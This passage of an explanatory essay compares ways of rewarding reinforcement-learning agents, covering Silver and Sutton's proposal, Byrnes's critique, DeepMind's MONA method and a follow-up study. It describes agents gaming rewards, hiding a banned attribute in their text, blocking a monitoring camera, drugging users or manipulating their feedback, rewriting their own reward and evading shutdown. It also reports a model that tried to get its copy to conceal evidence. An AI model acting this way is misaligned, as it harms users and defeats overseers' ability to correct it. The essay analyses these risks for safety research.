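| Reduce the cost of treatment and the risk of death | Very detailed, based on the true reward's code | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.27 means ranking about 64% of pairs correctly, and 0.85 means about 93%. Each figure averages only three attempts, and the directly written rewards varied a lot between attempts. Still, a more detailed description did little to help Gemini write the first goal's reward, while learning the weights from comparisons helped a great deal. But EARS did worse than writing the reward directly for one of the traffic goals.

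This modestly supports Silver and Sutton's idea of adjusting weights through feedback, although a language model gave the feedback and no user was affected by the results. The test also left out the main danger, which is that an agent trained on a reward written by EARS could exploit a mistake in it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no agent on those rewards, and their 500 runs came from agents learning from the true reward. A reward that ranks 93% of ordinary runs correctly may still give its highest score to terrible behaviour.

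### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a powerful agent would do that. Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents good motives. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably be such agents, but he expects their scheme to produce an agent that cooperates only while cooperating benefits it.

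His central argument is that an agent can game every available mix of measurements. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could take her tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for her sleep could drug her. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish results might start by acquiring as much money as possible, which it could use to pay tutors or bribe an examiner.

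The fitness example shows why changing the weights may not help. Suppose the agent discovers three tricks, and the last one uses a drug that slows the heart.

| Trick | Extra steps (thousands a day) | Extra sleep (hours) | Fall in resting heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the tracker to a paint shaker | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the user sedatives | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Give the user beta blockers | 0 | 0 | 18 |
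| Average of the three | 9 | 1 | 6 |

The average of the tricks beats both honest plans on all three measurements. So for any weights that reward more steps, more sleep or a lower heart rate, at least one trick scores higher than either plan. However often the user complains, the agent will only switch from one trick to another. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, where a sophisticated way of choosing where to stand doesn't help.

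Silver and Sutton's network could do more than compute a weighted sum. For instance, it might ignore 30,000 steps taken at a perfectly even rhythm, or check them against the user's location. Byrnes replies that the agent would then game the reward in a different way, because a capable agent will look for whatever the new rule fails to cover.

Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction has the same problem. If her feedback affects the reward, the agent can gain by pressuring or manipulating her into giving better feedback. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the feedback could be the agent's overall objective, and Byrnes raises the same objection to that version. Chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings have already learned a mild form of this manipulation.

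His next argument is about how an agent chooses between plans it has never tried. It has to decide before it receives the reward, so it relies on a *value function*, a learned prediction of how much reward a plan will bring. Training makes this prediction accurate for familiar plans, but it may be badly wrong for new ones. Usually the agent tries the plan, gets less reward than it predicted and corrects the prediction, but this correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function.

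Byrnes's clearest examples are human. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would feel very good. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward to fit what they already value. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relies on rewards to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

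Developers deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off and change the reward. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by going in circles, its designers could reward it for passing waypoints instead. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to make developers a lot of money. It fails when an agent can plan well enough to get around being switched off, as someone packs a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. Such an agent would behave well until people could no longer stop it. Some attempts at deception might fail first, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away these warning signs and think they had fixed the problem.

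This last step has the least direct evidence because it concerns agents more capable than any that developers have had to switch off. However, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence, which is a small example of the behaviour he describes.

Byrnes doesn't make the same prediction for chatbots trained mostly on human text. He argues that they inherit many of their habits from people, so a chatbot that seems kind probably isn't hiding indifference. An agent that learns almost everything from experience wouldn't inherit those habits. If he is right, the human data that Silver and Sutton want to move beyond may limit what an agent discovers and also make the agent safer.

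Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some very capable people care about others. In *Reward Function Design*, a later post, he explains why he doubts that a reward based only on visible behaviour can provide it. Punishing an agent whenever someone catches it lying teaches it to avoid getting caught, which earns the same reward as honesty. He has no finished design, but he suggests looking for rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do. Another option is to stop adjusting the agent's motives before they fit the flawed reward too closely, but then nobody knows how those half-formed motives will apply to new situations.

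### Correcting the agent in time

Silver argues for correction with a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which understands people's signs of happiness and distress. Once its paperclips began to upset people, it would switch to a different combination of measurements. He thinks such a system could be safer than today's because it adapts, but he doesn't claim to have the answers and says an enormous amount of research remains. The essay also concedes that the scheme can't guarantee alignment.

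This kind of correction works only if people notice the harm early, can report it, and can still reverse it. The case of the exhausted runner meets all three conditions. But a patient whose drug steadies her heartbeat while raising her risk of death may notice nothing wrong until it is too late. Byrnes adds that distress is also a measurement, and a capable agent could lower the measured level by changing how people express their distress.

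Sutton has challenged the fear itself. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he said these AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether people were projecting their fear onto them. Byrnes points out that the essay itself makes confident predictions about agents that don't exist yet. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which Sutton said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it. He also questions whether people should aim for permanent control. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. In these remarks, Sutton doesn't address how to keep agents from gaming the reward.

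One commenter on the critique suggested that gaming might limit an agent's abilities before the agent became dangerous. If agents learn to write research papers that look good but don't work, developers will have to solve the problem to make further progress, and the solution may help with safety too. Byrnes replied that developers can get useful work from an untrustworthy agent by withholding the reward until they are sure. Someone could give an agent $100,000 and promise to press a reward button only after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account, waiting a year and checking for crimes. This is grounded feedback with a long delay, and Byrnes expects it to work until the agent can seize the button. He doesn't think it would work for safety research, where experts have disagreed for years and a wrong argument might convince the person holding the button.

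Another commenter doubted that an agent would ever learn to coerce people. Early in training it would be too weak to succeed, so it would get bad feedback for trying and learn to avoid it. He answered that a chess program that has learned that losing its queen is bad can still discover a winning queen sacrifice. An agent that explores well enough to invent new science would presumably reconsider coercion too. Whether this happens depends largely on how thoroughly future agents explore, which the exchange didn't settle.

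### Rewarding foresight on purpose

The most developed alternative keeps a form of prejudgement in the reward deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, are worried about *multi-step reward hacking*, where one action sets up a reward that the agent collects later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step i favours the action that maximises

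r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces everything in the square brackets with a person's estimate:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's *approval*, her judgement of how useful the action will be later. She must give it without seeing what the action led to.

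Suppose the sleep assistant asks the man who wakes at four to keep a diary, which won't help him that night. An ordinary agent learns to suggest the diary if he later sleeps better, whereas a MONA agent learns to suggest it if the doctor thinks it will help. Now suppose the assistant changes a setting so that his tracker overcounts his sleep. An ordinary agent gets credit for every inflated reading that follows, but a MONA agent doesn't. The doctor doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as she sees no reason to approve of the change.

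The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that those tests will score | Writing correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the whole problem | Writing code that earned a lower measured reward but did better on hidden tests |
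| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version | Hiding the nationality in the rewritten text | Deciding about as well as possible without the nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks | Pushing in one block |

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step influenced the first.

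The loan task shows how subtle a hack can be. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The monitor had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it.

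Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on outcomes. A second model, which was no longer learning, read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The hack returned, because the agent learned to influence the second model through its tone. This result is a problem for anyone who wants to ground every reward in outcomes, and it conflicts with the advice of Liang and colleagues, whose simulated outcomes made a shop assistant more honest. Farquhar and colleagues consider the shop assistant's dishonesty a single-step hack, since one misleading message is enough to earn the reward. They would address it with other methods and keep outcomes out of the approval.

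MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. An agent could still flatter the overseer, or write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers have to choose steps small enough for a person to judge, and those steps might be very small for a very capable agent.

### What the overseer's approval costs

A MONA agent won't learn plans that nobody understands, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with their method, because its value surprised human experts. The later bedtime would also be out of reach as long as the doctor thought it a poor idea. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept much of the ceiling that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

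The overseer's own ability doesn't set that ceiling, though. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent could become far better than people, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it. The agent could also explain why an unfamiliar plan should work before the overseer approves it, and critics or a debate might help her assess the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations make single-step hacking more likely, since the agent can earn approval by being persuasive.

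How much the agent can discover depends on how the overseer forms her approval. The researchers describe six ways, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans whose value she can't see |
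| She consults a prediction market or a research team | They may predict a high reward without telling her that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| She waits for the real outcome | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

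They expect the second to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Developers could also let the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead and use approval for everything after that. In the camera task, learning from rewards further ahead helped the agent when the approval was unreliable, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing perfect approval in the camera task with approval that a program had to learn. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the DeepMind team's released data, without repeating the full training. He then trained one simple model to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward.

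| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best of Heath's runs) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the absence of cheating may be weak evidence of safety. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he did most of them only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have learned to block the camera. Either way, the perfect approval in the original experiment depended on already knowing the right behaviour, and no overseer of a superhuman agent would have that knowledge.

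### Should agents use plans that nobody understands?

Silver and Sutton agree with Farquhar and colleagues that training on outcomes leads agents to plans that people wouldn't have thought of and may not understand. Silver and Sutton want to allow such plans and correct the agent's goal if people dislike the results. Farquhar and colleagues would use MONA to prevent the agent from learning them when a mistake could be serious and nobody can be sure of detecting it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose hacks developers can probably still find and fix.

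Byrnes finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that an agent will probably need long-term goals to reach human-level general intelligence, but unlike them, he considers this bad news.

It was easy to accept baffling moves in Go because the rules define winning exactly, so a move that wins more games is a good move. When the reward is only a proxy, a baffling plan may score well because it is a discovery or because the measurement is faulty, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which. Suppose a good plan gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10. Allowing plans that nobody understands is then worthwhile on average if more than half of them are good. If a bad plan loses 1,000 points, about 99% of them have to be good. A later bedtime is close to the first case, since the man can go back to his old routine after a bad week. An agent with access to bank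 accounts and other people's computers may be closer to the second case.

Human approval also allows a slower kind of discovery. The doctor could withhold her approval of the later bedtime but agree to a small trial, then change her mind if the patients slept better. People would learn from the outcome before the assistant did, and could check whether the improvement was real. But if the trial's results fed straight into the assistant's reward, the process would be ordinary reinforcement learning again, and the assistant would have a reason to influence the trial.
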